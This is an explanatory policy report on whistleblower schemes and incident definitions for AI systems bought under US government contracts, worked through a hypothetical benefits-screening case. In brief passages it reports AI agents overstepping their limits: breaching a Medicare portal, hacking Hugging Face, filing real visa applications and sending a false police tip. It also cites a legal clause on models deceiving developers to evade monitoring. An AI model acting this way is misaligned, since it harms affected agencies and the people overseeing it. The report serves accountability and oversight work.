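# Whistleblower rewards and protections for reporting AI incidents in government contracts

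## AI contractors, insiders and the three kinds of reporting scheme

Governments use AI systems, often bought from private companies, to screen benefit claims, scan medical images and watch computer networks for intruders. When a system goes wrong, the company's engineers are often the first to notice. Whistleblower schemes are meant to bring what they know to the government. A whistleblower is someone, usually an insider, who reports wrongdoing or danger to a person or body able to act on it. Some schemes pay for reports, some forbid employers to punish the people who make them, and some collect honest reports of error on the promise that nobody will suffer for reporting. Governments have used these methods for decades against fraud and in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, but their application to AI is new and largely unfinished.

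An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, operates outside its approved limits or seriously underperforms. Some definitions also include near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not.

### How a government buys an AI system

The company that signs a contract with an agency, called the prime contractor, rarely does all the work alone. It may hire subcontractors for tasks such as cleaning the data or connecting the system to the agency's old databases, and they may hire subcontractors of their own. The product is often built on a general-purpose model from a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which may have no contract with the agency and know little about what its model does there. The agency user, such as a caseworker, reads the system's output and acts on it.

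A caseworker sees one decision at a time, and a wrong denial looks the same on screen as a right one. Often the claimant does not appeal. To find the error rate, someone has to draw a sample of past decisions, work out the correct answer for each and count the errors. The contractor's engineers have good reason to do this because they need the error rate to tune the system. They also hold the logs and know which version of the model was running on which day, while the agency may get only a summary. If the model supplier changes the model, accuracy can fall without any visible change on the caseworker's screen.

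An agency can narrow the gap by including in the contract a right to access the logs and run its own tests. Trade secrecy widens the gap. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats secrecy and the opacity of AI systems as reasons to turn to whistleblowers, since both keep outsiders from examining how a system makes decisions. It also describes whistleblower protection as only a partial solution while the secrecy remains.

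### A hypothetical benefits case

The following case is hypothetical and will serve as the example throughout.

A contractor supplies a benefits agency with an AI system that screens claims. The contract is worth $20 million, billed in 24 equal monthly invoices of about $833,000. The contractor has certified to the agency that the system gets 3 percent of claims wrong. One of the contractor's engineers checks a sample of recent decisions and finds an error rate of 9 percent. The engineer also finds a batch of claims from people who qualified for benefits but were denied them. Nobody has told the agency about these denials.

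This story leaves several legally important facts open. The 3 percent figure may have been true when the contractor certified it, and the system may have got worse since. Or someone may have known all along that the figure was false. The engineer may be unable to tell which. The wrongful denials hurt the claimants, but they may have saved the agency some benefit payments, which matters if a reward depends on what the government lost.

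### Why the agency may not hear of it

The contractor could tell the agency itself. Companies do sometimes report their own failures to governments, though recent examples suggest they can be slow to do so. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta 2026) recounts how an OpenAI agent breached the statistics portal of Australia's Medicare system. OpenAI informed the government a month after discovering the breach, by writing to a general public inbox. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer 2026) describes two episodes from Anthropic's tests. In one, a model that was supposed to fill out a practice form found the real one on a live State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications. In the other, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and notified the department in early October.

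The affected agencies had not bought any of these AI systems, so the episodes are not direct evidence about contractors. They do show how long a government can go without learning of an AI failure that affects its own systems. In the Philadelphia case, most of the delay came before Anthropic knew. No whistleblower scheme can shorten that part of the delay, because an insider can only report what somebody inside has noticed.

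*Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) found no broad US legal requirement for AI developers to disclose dangerous model behaviour publicly, and Fischer and Presta found no federal law that clearly requires companies to report an agent that breaks out of its limits. California gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident. But according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, when OpenAI agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face, California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold. In October 2026 a White House task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) traced this move to Anthropic's reports about government systems.

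These reporting rules are aimed at the developers of advanced models. A firm that sells a benefits screener would mainly owe the agency whatever notice its contract requires, which may not be much. If the firm doesn't report an incident, the agency may have to rely on one of the firm's engineers to do so.

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 whistleblowers drawn at random from public lists of notable cases. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and came from 15 industries. At least 90 percent of the whistleblowers were employees of the organisation that did wrong, and about four in five of those were mid-level staff or executives. Fear of retaliation, social pressure and doubt that anyone would act on the report each appeared in 40 to 80 percent of cases. The fear was well founded, since 57 to 67 percent of the group suffered retaliation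 (dismissal, demotion, blacklisting or other harm for making a report). The ranges reflect cases where the record was unclear. The sample is small and includes only famous cases in which the report eventually got through, so it cannot show how many people saw something similar and kept quiet.

### What each kind of scheme offers

Reward schemes offer people money for reporting, and in the United States they take two main forms. In a qui tam suit under the False Claims Act, a private person sues a contractor for cheating the government and keeps a share of what the government recovers. Under an award programme, an agency pays for tips that lead to successful enforcement. Governments offer these rewards because ordinary fraud costs them so much. *The Joker's Wild* (Baker, 2026) cites an official estimate that the federal government loses between $233 billion and $521 billion to fraud each year.

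A reward offers some compensation to an engineer who expects to lose a job, and perhaps a career, for reporting. Financial incentives played a part in 27 percent of Beri and Baker's cases, even though rewards were rarely available, while at least 87 percent of the whistleblowers had apparently moral reasons. So a reward probably does more to help people who already want to report go through with it than to make people want to report. These schemes also pay only for evidence of a violation that ends in a recovery or a penalty. The engineer's 9 percent figure could bring a large reward if the contractor knowingly billed on a false certification. The batch of wrongful denials might earn nothing by itself, although the claimants would surely think it the more important discovery.

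Protection schemes shield employees from retaliation, or at least give them a remedy afterwards. Federal law forbids contractors and subcontractors to punish staff for certain reports to certain recipients. According to a U.S. House of Representatives fact sheet, these include reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The benefits engineer is therefore better protected when reporting such dangers than many people at AI companies. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that protections for private-sector workers generally cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, whereas many of the dangers that worry AI insiders break no law. An employee's legal protection can thus change when their company sells to the government. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also notes that public-sector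 protections may in some cases reach private employees when the government procures AI. However, protection doesn't include a financial reward, and it does little to stop colleagues from shunning the engineer.

Non-punitive reporting addresses a different fear, that of being blamed for the error itself. The people who know most about a mistake are often the people who made it. Between 20 and 33 percent of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample had some part in the wrongdoing they reported. If the engineer wrote the test that produced the 3 percent figure, a ban on retaliation would be of limited use, since an employer can generally still discipline someone for bad work. A scheme that limits punishment for honest errors would help, and it could also cover events with no culprit, such as a model that slowly drifted or a wrongful denial that a caseworker caught in time. *New AI Incident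 Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026) describes a programme along these lines that a House subcommittee proposed for the Pentagon in May 2026 and that could include contractors and subcontractors at any tier.

Doubt that anyone will act is harder to overcome with these offers, because it depends on the office that receives the report. A programme that pays well but doesn't answer messages will get few second reports. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) asked where a whistleblower at an AI lab would go, and proposed a voluntary national hub to receive incident reports. Beri and Baker recommend giving the office enough staff and money to sift the tips it gets.

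Rewards and non-punitive reporting can also conflict. To win a reward under a fraud law, the reporter needs proof of what managers knew and when, and non-punitive reporting depends on people writing exactly that down without fear. Hoefer points out that a candid account of what failed and what engineers knew at the time helps prevent the next failure, but could be just as valuable to a plaintiff or a prosecutor. A contractor that expects a fraud suit therefore has reason to tell its staff to write less. If the government instead promised never to use such reports against the company, a contractor that lied about its error rate could report the 9 percent itself and gain immunity. Protection is easier to combine with either scheme, so long as it covers the person who reports and not the company.

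Rewards put pressure on internal reporting too. Many employers would like engineers to come to them first, and for a simple bug that may well be the fastest way to get it fixed, but a cash reward gives engineers a reason to go to the government instead. Law360's *Racing Against Whistleblowers Could Cost Companies* reports experts' concern that new Justice Department rewards will push companies to rush their internal investigations to reach the government before a whistleblower does, and that this could backfire. An agency that is still paying monthly invoices will want to hear about a problem early, but an early report will be less useful if the contractor has not yet worked out which claimants the system wrongly refused.

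### The position in December 2026

US law already rewards reports of contract fraud and protects many contractor employees, while schemes specific to AI incidents are mostly proposals. The Department of Justice's *FOCUS Initiative for Data Miners Filing Qui Tam Complaints* deals with private suits over fraud on benefits programmes, and the department's corporate whistleblower awards cover procurement fraud, according to Sidley's *DOJ Loosens the Whistleblower Program’s Bar on “Other Program” Claimants*. In October the department announced a further $25 million programme covering certain healthcare offences and fraud on government programmes, as Viviani (2026) reported in *New $25 million whistleblower program promises big payouts sooner, DOJ says*. A bill to strengthen contractor protection reached the House floor on 30 November, but the House postponed the vote after a quorum objection,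 according to Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026). Federal protection written for AI staff has only been proposed, in bills that include the AI Whistleblower Protection Act and an amendment to the annual defence bill that would also cover contractors. A bill from the Office of Rep. Lieu (2026) would support voluntary tracking of AI incidents, and the federal guidance on incidents and near misses published in October is also voluntary. No government appears to pay specifically for reports of AI incidents, so an AI insider who wants a reward has to qualify under a general scheme, such as the US securities and commodities programmes. Those pay 10 to 30 percent of the money collected when a tip leads to sanctions of at least $1 million, according to *Blowing the Whistle as an AI Employee*, a guide from KKC, a law firm that represents whistleblowers.

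## Which AI incidents a programme would cover

Any scheme for reporting AI incidents needs a rule about which events count. Lawmakers have written several such rules for different purposes, and a report that meets one may not meet another. This matters most to an insider who must decide, before speaking to anyone, whether the law covers what they have seen.

### The Pentagon definitions

The most detailed US definitions are those for the proposed Pentagon reporting programme, in the House version of the annual defence bill. A subcommittee draft from May 2026, the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, treated an event as a "covered AI incident" if an AI system did any of the following:

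- caused unintended operational, safety or security harm
- operated outside approved safety, legal or mission guardrails
- materially degraded mission performance or reliability, either in real use or in a realistic test environment
- operated in a way that could foreseeably have caused significant unintended harm of the same kinds

The harm clause covers any unintended harm, however slight, but the near-miss clause applies only if the harm would have been significant, which excludes many trivial scares. Because the harm must be unintended, a weapon that destroys its target as planned is not an incident. Read literally, the harm clause also excludes harm caused by an official who deliberately sets a benefits system to refuse valid claims, although the system might then be outside its legal guardrails.

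The performance clause is harder to apply because "degrades" implies a comparison and the draft gives no baseline. The benefits engineer's 9 percent error rate is a decline if the system once achieved 3 percent. If the rate was always 9 percent, the system has not degraded, though it falls well short of what the contractor certified. If the caseworkers it replaced had a 12 percent error rate, the system is an improvement.

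The full committee widened the definition in June. The text it reported, the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), adds cases where a system fails to respond when an operator orders it to disengage, or operates in a manner that "raises concerns regarding system control and autonomy". An operator can usually tell whether a system failed to respond to an order to stop. The clause about control is much vaguer because it doesn't require harm, a risk of harm or a broken rule. The June text also covers a system that operates outside its "authorized parameters", and those parameters could include a technical setting that nobody had thought of as a safety guardrail.

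None of this is law yet. The full House had passed its bill by mid-October, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The wording may change because the two chambers were still reconciling their versions that month, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

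Both House texts also define a "covered AI vulnerability". A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit or that could lead to an incident, and it can exist for years before anything happens. The House definition covers any exploitable weakness or "systemic issue" in an AI system or a related component, provided it could materially affect the mission, compromise the system's integrity, create a safety risk or lead to unintended behaviour. The term "systemic issue" extends the definition well beyond computer security. For example, it would include training data that under-represents disabled claimants. Such data would not meet the definition that the same bill uses for security flaws in federal contractors' systems, which comes from the Homeland Security Act and covers features that help someone defeat a security control.

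### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would forbid retaliation against AI staff who report an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation", or conduct they reasonably believe to be one.

An AI security vulnerability is a security lapse that could let someone acquire, by theft or otherwise, AI technology that matches or exceeds the state of the art at the time. This is far narrower than the Pentagon's similar-sounding term. A flaw that would let a foreign government copy a leading lab's newest model would qualify. A flaw in the benefits screener that exposed claimants' medical records would not, because it puts data at risk rather than the technology, and a claims screener is unlikely to be state of the art.

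An AI violation can be any breach of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. The second definition doesn't require a breach of law, but it does require a failure to respond. It may therefore not cover an engineer who reports a dangerous flaw on the day of discovery, before managers have had a chance to act. Drafters could close this gap by covering the danger itself, as the existing law for contractor employees does for public health and safety.

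The bill also excludes common commercial products that contain AI, such as word processors and map navigation. This should make little difference to staff who build custom systems for an agency, but agencies also buy a lot of ordinary office software. A court could still find that the bill covers these products, because the exclusion appears in the definition of an "artificial system", while the bill's definition of artificial intelligence separately includes techniques such as machine learning.

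### California, the EU and the OECD

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, has the narrowest definition of the group. A "critical safety incident" can arise in four ways:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), alters them or steals them, and death or injury results
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
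- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm
- a model deceives its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The law applies the term "catastrophic" only to certain dangers that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Because this threshold is so high, California officials could easily decide that the hacking of Hugging Face did not meet it.

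Under the EU AI Act, an incident or malfunction of an AI system is a "serious incident" if it leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights. Near misses do not count. The rights clause is the most likely to matter for public services. The Act classes systems that authorities use to judge eligibility for essential benefits as high-risk. If an AI system screening benefit claims wrongly refused disabled claimants more often than others, the discrimination might well make this a serious incident. Random errors across all claimants would be harder to classify as one.

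The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published non-binding definitions in 2024. Its definition of an "AI incident" resembles the EU's but has a lower threshold for severity and also covers breaches of labour and intellectual property rights. It defines an "AI hazard" as an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident, so the term covers ongoing weaknesses as well as near misses. The OECD can define hazards this broadly because nobody faces a penalty for failing to report one to it.

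### Incidents and wrongdoing

The Pentagon definitions describe the behaviour and condition of AI systems, whereas an AI violation is something people do or fail to do. A programme's design depends heavily on distinguishing incidents from violations, because either can occur without the other. A benefits screener can drift from 3 to 9 percent because claimants' circumstances have changed, even though everyone at the contractor has worked honestly. A contractor that invents a test result has lied to the agency, even if the system works well and no claimant has suffered.

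Failures and wrongdoing often overlap in how the company responds to a failure. Once managers know about the 9 percent, they can tell the agency, stay silent or send a report that calls it a minor fluctuation. Silence or a misleading description can be wrongdoing even if the failure was blameless, depending on what the law and the contract require the company to disclose. A new reporting duty therefore creates new ways to break the law. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a bill from Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand that would require large Pentagon AI contractors to submit information about their models and certify, at least every 90 days, that it is still accurate and complete. A contractor that knowingly left out a reportable incident would then also have signed a false certification.

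An insider can usually see the event but not what other people knew about it, since the proof may be in emails the insider has never seen. If a programme accepts only reports of violations, the insider has to guess what those people knew. Investigators can work that out themselves if the programme accepts reports of events. A reward can still depend on what they find, because the government pays it at the end of the case.

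### Nine categories of reportable event

The table lists the main categories. Its last column is accurate only where the relevant law applies to the contractor and system in question, and often it will not. For example, the Pentagon programme would cover only AI within the Department of Defense, and SB 53 applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

| Category | Who would see it | Evidence an insider might hold | Definitions that reach it |
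|---|---|---|---|
| Actual harm | Agency users, the people affected, the contractor's support staff | Case records, complaints, system logs | Pentagon incident; OECD incident; EU if serious or a breach of protected rights; SB 53 only in extreme cases |
| Near miss | The user who caught it, engineers reading logs | Records of overrides and alerts | Pentagon incident if the harm would have been significant; OECD hazard |
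| Operation outside approved limits | Operators, monitoring engineers | Settings and logs to compare with the approval | Pentagon incident; OECD hazard if harm is plausible; SB 53 only for certain deception by a model |
| Degraded performance | Engineers who sample and check results | Error rates over time, the checked sample | Pentagon incident if material; possibly Pentagon vulnerability; OECD hazard if harm is plausible |
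| Security weakness | Security staff, subcontractors that host the system | Scan results, unresolved repair tickets | Pentagon vulnerability; OECD hazard if harm is plausible; whistleblower bill if someone could take state-of-the-art AI |
| Misuse of government data | Data engineers, subcontractors that clean the data | Access logs, lists of training files | Whistleblower bill if it breaks federal law; OECD incident if it breaches privacy or other protected rights |
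| Undisclosed change of model | Deployment engineers, the model supplier | Version history, release notes | Pentagon incident if the new version is outside authorised parameters or performs materially worse |
| False test results | Test engineers, staff who prepare bids and certificates | Raw results that differ from those submitted | Whistleblower bill if it breaks federal law |
| Concealment of an earlier incident | Managers, lawyers, staff who investigated it | Drafts, messages, dates on which people learned of it | Whistleblower bill if it breaks federal law or leaves a serious danger unaddressed |

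The Pentagon's incident definition does not directly cover false test results or concealment, the categories most likely to support a fraud case. Every clause requires an AI system to have done something, but it is people who falsify results and hide incidents. A programme that relied on this definition alone would have no category for a contractor that lied about a faulty system. The simplest remedy would be to make false statements about testing and the concealment of a covered incident separately reportable.

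Suppliers update their models often, and most updates are harmless or helpful. Under the Pentagon text, an undisclosed change of model is reportable only because of its effects or because the agency authorised one particular version. The people best placed to notice the change seldom know what the agency approved, so they may not realise that it matters.

### The costs of broad and narrow definitions

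A broad definition may bring in more reports than anyone can read. Suppose the benefits screener handles 10,000 claims a month and gets 9 percent of them wrong. If each wrong decision is a separate incident, this one $20 million contract produces 900 reports a month, and it would still produce 300 if the system met its promised error rate of 3 percent. If a sustained rise in the error rate counts as one incident, the contractor files a single report. The House texts do not specify how to count incidents, and for a system that makes routine decisions in bulk, this may affect the number of reports more than any other choice of wording.

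Broad definitions also leave contractors unsure of their obligations. Lawyers at Wiley, a firm with a government contracts practice, raised this objection to the May draft in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD*. They called the definitions "incredibly broad" and noted that the draft covered harms beyond cyber incidents without defining them. They also found it unclear who would have to report. They suggested that contractors might become more hesitant to share unfinished models with the government if those models were subject to broad reporting of vulnerabilities. The government would then see less of a model when its faults are cheapest to fix.

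Part of the answer to concerns about the volume of reports is that reporting an incident is not an accusation, and most incidents should need only a small response. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, an official would sort reports by whether they call for action across the department, within one programme or locally, and only the department-wide cases would require a formal plan to correct the problem. This would make a large volume of reports easier for the Pentagon to manage, but it would help contractors less, because they would still have to decide what to report.

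The lawyers seem to be right about unfinished models. The performance clause covers only real or realistic conditions, which partly protects early prototypes, but the vulnerability definition has no such limit and the programme would extend to development and testing. Congress could exempt weaknesses that the contractor fixes before the agency's acceptance tests. The agency would lose some early warnings, but it might see the models sooner. The lawyers' complaint about vagueness is also stronger now than when they made it on 2 June, because the committee has since added its clause on control and autonomy.

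The Banks–Gillibrand bill has a narrower design. Vincent reports that it would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to further conditions. They would have 72 hours from discovery to report national security incidents such as the theft of model weights, and seven days to report material vulnerabilities or worrying behaviour by a model. The threshold would make it fairly clear to firms whether they were covered. In 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with four companies that build frontier models, so suppliers of that size would have to prepare. But a contractor with a $5 million deal to build a targeting tool could be outside the rules however badly the tool failed. The seven-day period also starts only when the company discovers that a problem is material, which gives it a reason to delay that judgement.

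Definitions based on rule-breaking have a different weakness, since some dangers break no rule. If the benefits contract sets no maximum error rate, a 9 percent error rate may not breach anything. SB 53's loss-of-control clause has a similar gap. If a frontier model escapes its developer's control and an engineer shuts it down before anyone is hurt, the clause does not cover the event, even though a report of it would be among the most useful warnings the state could receive.

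No single threshold can deal with all these problems. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends designing thresholds around a policy's goals and allowing them to change as the technology does. For AI contracts, this suggests defining an incident separately for each legal consequence. Protection from retaliation can be broad, because covering one more honest report places little burden on the government. Compulsory reporting needs narrower terms that a contractor's staff can apply without hiring a lawyer, since the company may face penalties for mistakes. A reward for exposing fraud can require a proven violation.

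### Sorting the benefits case

The batch of wrongful denials is the clearest part of the hypothetical case because it is actual harm. If a civilian agency adopted the Pentagon wording, the denials would probably count as operational harm, though the bill does not define the term. Wrong denials that caseworkers reversed before notices went out would be near misses. A programme would also have to decide whether one mistaken letter was significant enough to count.

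How the 9 percent error rate is classified depends on its history. If the system achieved 3 percent when the contractor certified it, the incident is degraded performance. The cause might be a new version of the underlying model, and if the contractor knew about the new version and did not disclose it, the incident is also an undisclosed change of model.

The 3 percent figure could also have been wrong from the start without anyone lying. Suppose the contractor tested the system on 33 claims and found one error, a rate of 3 percent. A system with a true error rate of 9 percent would make no more than one error in 33 claims about 19 percent of the time. In that case the contractor ran a poor test and believed the result, but the gap between the certified rate and the true one could still count as a systemic issue under the Pentagon's definition of a vulnerability. If instead someone ran a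 larger test, saw 9 percent and wrote down 3, that would be a case of false test results. An engineer who can find the original test file may be able to tell which happened from the number of claims in it.

Whether the contractor has concealed anything depends on dates. When the engineer finishes the sample, nobody has hidden anything from the agency. That changes if a manager reads the result and the contractor then sends its next $833,000 invoice without mentioning it. The engineer should therefore note when each manager received the result.

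## When an incident breaches a contract

Whether an AI system's failure breaches a contract depends on what the contract required of the system, what the contractor told the agency about it, and what the contractor had to report once it knew of the failure. A breach may let the agency demand a correction, withhold payment or end the contract. A False Claims Act case also requires proof that the contractor knew its claim for payment was false and that the falsehood was material, meaning important enough to affect payment. Such a case must rest on a specific duty, so a whistleblower needs to know which duties the contractor had.

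### Performance specifications

The simplest breach occurs when a system fails to meet a numerical requirement in the contract. Suppose the benefits contract requires the screener to get no more than 3 percent of claims wrong, measured each month on a random sample of 1,000 decisions. A measured error rate of 9 percent would breach the contract even if everyone at the contractor worked honestly. The sample is large enough that the true rate is very probably between 7 and 11 percent. If the 3 percent figure appears only in a sales presentation, the agency may have no performance term to enforce.

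Federal policy encourages agencies to include such terms in their contracts but does not add them automatically. In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued two memos on AI. M-25-21 requires agencies to test and monitor high-impact systems, including many that decide on benefits. M-25-22 covers purchasing and directs agencies to include terms on matters such as data rights and performance monitoring. A further memo in December 2025 directed agencies to write the administration's "unbiased AI principles" into contracts for large language models, the kind of model behind chatbots. These memos bind agencies, not companies, so a contractor does not breach its contract by failing to meet a term the agency left out.

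The law firm Bradley (2026) reads M-25-22 as directing every agency to adopt requirements similar to those of the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs many of the government's shared purchasing contracts. GSA's AI clause, 552.239-7001, went through drafts in March and June 2026. At the end of September, GSA issued it as a class deviation, which lets an agency use new contract terms before it finishes formal rulemaking. The clause became mandatory for new GSA solicitations on 19 October. Contracting officers, who sign and manage contracts, may add such changes to existing contracts "with appropriate consideration" (Koses, 2026, *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*), which in practice means the contractor has to get something in return.

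The March draft applied to AI systems in general. The final clause applies only when the government buys a product in which a large language model is a material feature and that model handles government data, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. A claims screener built on an older kind of statistical model can refuse just as many valid claims, but the clause does not cover it.

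Even where the clause applies, it sets no maximum error rate. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the contractor must use "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritise accuracy and must have it acknowledge uncertainty. A 9 percent error rate would be evidence of poor effort but not proof, since a careful contractor can also build an inaccurate system. In Will's *‘Hallelujah’* (2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology raised the concern that an administration could read the vague wording broadly to put political pressure on a supplier.

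The clause gives the agency more power over a bad system than over the company that sold it. The agency can run its own automated tests and suspend use at any time. If it ends the contract for cause, the clause caps the contractor's liability for the cost of shutting the system down at 25 percent of the affected order's value. That would be $5 million if the whole benefits contract were a single order.

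### Certifications

A certification of past performance covers only the period it describes. If the benefits contractor certified that the system had a 3 percent error rate in its March test, that statement remains true even if the error rate later rises. But if the contractor certified that the rate would stay at or below 3 percent, it made a continuing promise, which is broken if the rate rises above 3 percent.

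Many contracts require the contractor to state on each invoice that the work meets the contract's terms, so an uncorrected fault can lead to a new false statement each month. If the engineer reports the 9 percent rate to managers just before the tenth of the 24 invoices, 15 invoices worth $12.5 million are still to come. The contractor can correct the system, disclose the fault, or send each invoice with a statement it now has reason to think is false.

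GSA cannot simply add a certification of accuracy to its standard clause. According to Koses's memo, its regulation must not require a certification unless a federal statute on the subject allows it. The AI clause relies instead on documents, notices and attestations from subcontractors, which can also mislead an agency. If a prime contractor honestly passes on a subcontractor's false attestation, the person who knows it is false probably works for the subcontractor.

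A pending government-wide rule on cyber incidents would also require companies bidding for federal work to represent that the incident reports they have already submitted are current, accurate and complete, according to Morgan Lewis' *Cybersecurity Rules, GSA Fraud Referrals, and the Army’s Janus Program*. A contractor that had played down an incident in a report would then repeat the falsehood in its next bid.

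### Security terms

Security terms are more detailed than most promises about AI performance. A Pentagon contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, requires contractors that hold certain sensitive defence information to follow a federal security standard, SP 800-171. In July 2026 the Pentagon paused part of its programme for certifying that contractors meet the standard, but Morgan Lewis notes that the underlying duties remain.

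Most civilian contractors may soon face similar terms. On 23 June 2026, the council that writes the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal purchasing, proposed a rule on "controlled unclassified information". The rule would extend duties that have traditionally applied to defence firms to civilian contractors, according to Mayer Brown's *FAR Council Proposes Revised CUI Safeguarding and Incident-Reporting Framework* (2026). Controlled unclassified information includes personal information such as Social Security numbers, so it would probably cover the benefits claimants' files. Procurement lawyers expected a final rule as early as the end of 2026, according to Starks's *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data are nearing the finish line* (2026).

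An AI project can breach such terms through ordinary work, for example if a subcontractor copies claimants' files to an unapproved server to retrain the screener. GSA's June draft also prohibited contractors from using government data to train or improve a language model, as Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) explained in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*. An engineer can prove this kind of breach with access logs and a list of training files, which is often easier than proving why a model makes mistakes. Starks reports that the government has increasingly used the False Claims Act since 2022 to punish contractors with weak cyber safeguards.

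### Duties to report an incident

A contractor can also breach its contract by failing to report a problem. The GSA clause gives the contractor seven calendar days to report a material change that materially increases bias, weakens safety guardrails, or degrades the performance or truthfulness of the model's output. The contractor has 72 hours to report a material violation of the clause itself.

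Only a change triggers the seven-day duty. If the supplier releases a new version of the model and the screener's error rate triples, the contractor has to tell the agency. But the error rate can rise just as far without any change to the product if claimants' circumstances shift. A court might read "change" to include a decline in results, but the contractor would have a good argument against that reading.

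GSA's drafts treated incidents mainly as a matter of data security. The March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), required notice of any confirmed or suspected incident within 72 hours and daily updates until the contractor resolved it. It defined incidents using federal information-security law, which covers threats to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information, and violations of law or security policy. Read literally, "violations of law" could include an unlawful refusal of benefits, though a court might well limit the phrase to computer security. The June draft removed this ambiguity by requiring notice of incidents "affecting the handling of government data", in the words of Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026).

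The Pentagon's cyber incident clause has the same focus. It gives contractors 72 hours to report actions taken through computer networks that compromise or could harm an information system or its data. It applies to systems that hold covered defence information and to support that the Pentagon considers operationally critical. A contractor could have to report a hacker who alters a targeting model, but would not have to report under this clause that a model misidentifies vehicles because its developer trained it badly.

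The proposed rule on controlled unclassified information also has a 72-hour deadline, up from eight hours in a January 2025 draft. Starks reports that the earlier draft covered suspected incidents, implying that the new one does not, but Greenberg Traurig's *RFO Rulemaking Gives Contractors a Second Opportunity to Comment* describes the new one as covering them too. The separate government-wide rule on cyber incidents, FAR Case 2021-017, would apply more widely to contracts involving information technology. As proposed, it would require a first report within eight hours and updates every 72 hours. The government aimed to publish the final rule in September 2026 and had not yet done so early that month.

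| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSA AI clause | A material change that makes a language model materially worse in listed ways | Seven calendar days | In force since 19 October 2026 for new GSA solicitations |
| GSA AI clause | A material violation of the clause | 72 hours | Same |
| Defence cyber incident clause | A cyber incident affecting covered systems, information or support | 72 hours from discovery | In force |
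| Controlled unclassified information rule | Unauthorised access to the information | 72 hours from discovery | Proposed June 2026 |
| Government-wide cyber incident rule | A cyber incident | Eight hours in the proposed text | Final text unpublished in early September 2026 |
| Mandatory disclosure clause | Credible evidence of certain crimes or a False Claims Act violation | "Timely" | In force |

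### The duty to disclose known fraud

The mandatory disclosure clause, FAR 52.203-13, applies to contracts above several million dollars that last at least 120 days, so it would cover the $20 million benefits contract. The contractor must disclose credible evidence that one of its principals, employees, agents or subcontractors has violated the civil False Claims Act or committed certain federal crimes, including fraud and bribery, in connection with the contract. It must send the disclosure in writing to the agency's inspector general, with a copy to the contracting officer. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Contractor Disclosure Program* receives these disclosures for the Pentagon.

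The clause requires the company, not the engineer, to disclose evidence of wrongdoing, and evidence of a fault alone is not enough. The engineer's new sample would not meet that standard by itself, because the decline may be innocent. An old test file showing 9 percent, together with a certificate signed the same week for 3 percent, probably would. If the engineer sends both documents to the compliance office, the company has to decide whether the evidence is credible, and the internal report can make it much harder for the company to claim that it did not know.

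No fixed number of days defines a "timely" disclosure. The main pressure to disclose comes from debarment rules, which let the government exclude a company from new contracts if its principals knowingly fail to disclose in time. The same rules apply if they knowingly fail to disclose a significant overpayment, so a company can be at risk for keeping money it received by mistake. Under GSA's regulation, contracting officers also refer serious performance deficiencies to the official who decides on debarment, even when there is no fraud. Deficiencies that persist or affect several contracts may be enough to start a case.

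### Incidents that trigger no duty

The batch of wrongful denials shows the largest gap in these rules. The denials may have left people without money for rent, but the cyber clauses do not require the contractor to report them because nobody broke into the system, took the claimants' data or interrupted the service. If the contractor had instead exposed the claimants' Social Security numbers, the proposed information rule would give it 72 hours to report.

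Some contracts have no terms on accuracy or notice. An older contract may predate the GSA clause, and an agency that buys outside GSA's contracts may never have adopted similar terms. The engineer may then have evidence of serious harm that broke no contract term. Near misses are even harder to tie to a breach. A caseworker who catches 50 wrongful refusals before the letters go out may have prevented any breach, but the agency would still benefit from knowing why the screener produced them.

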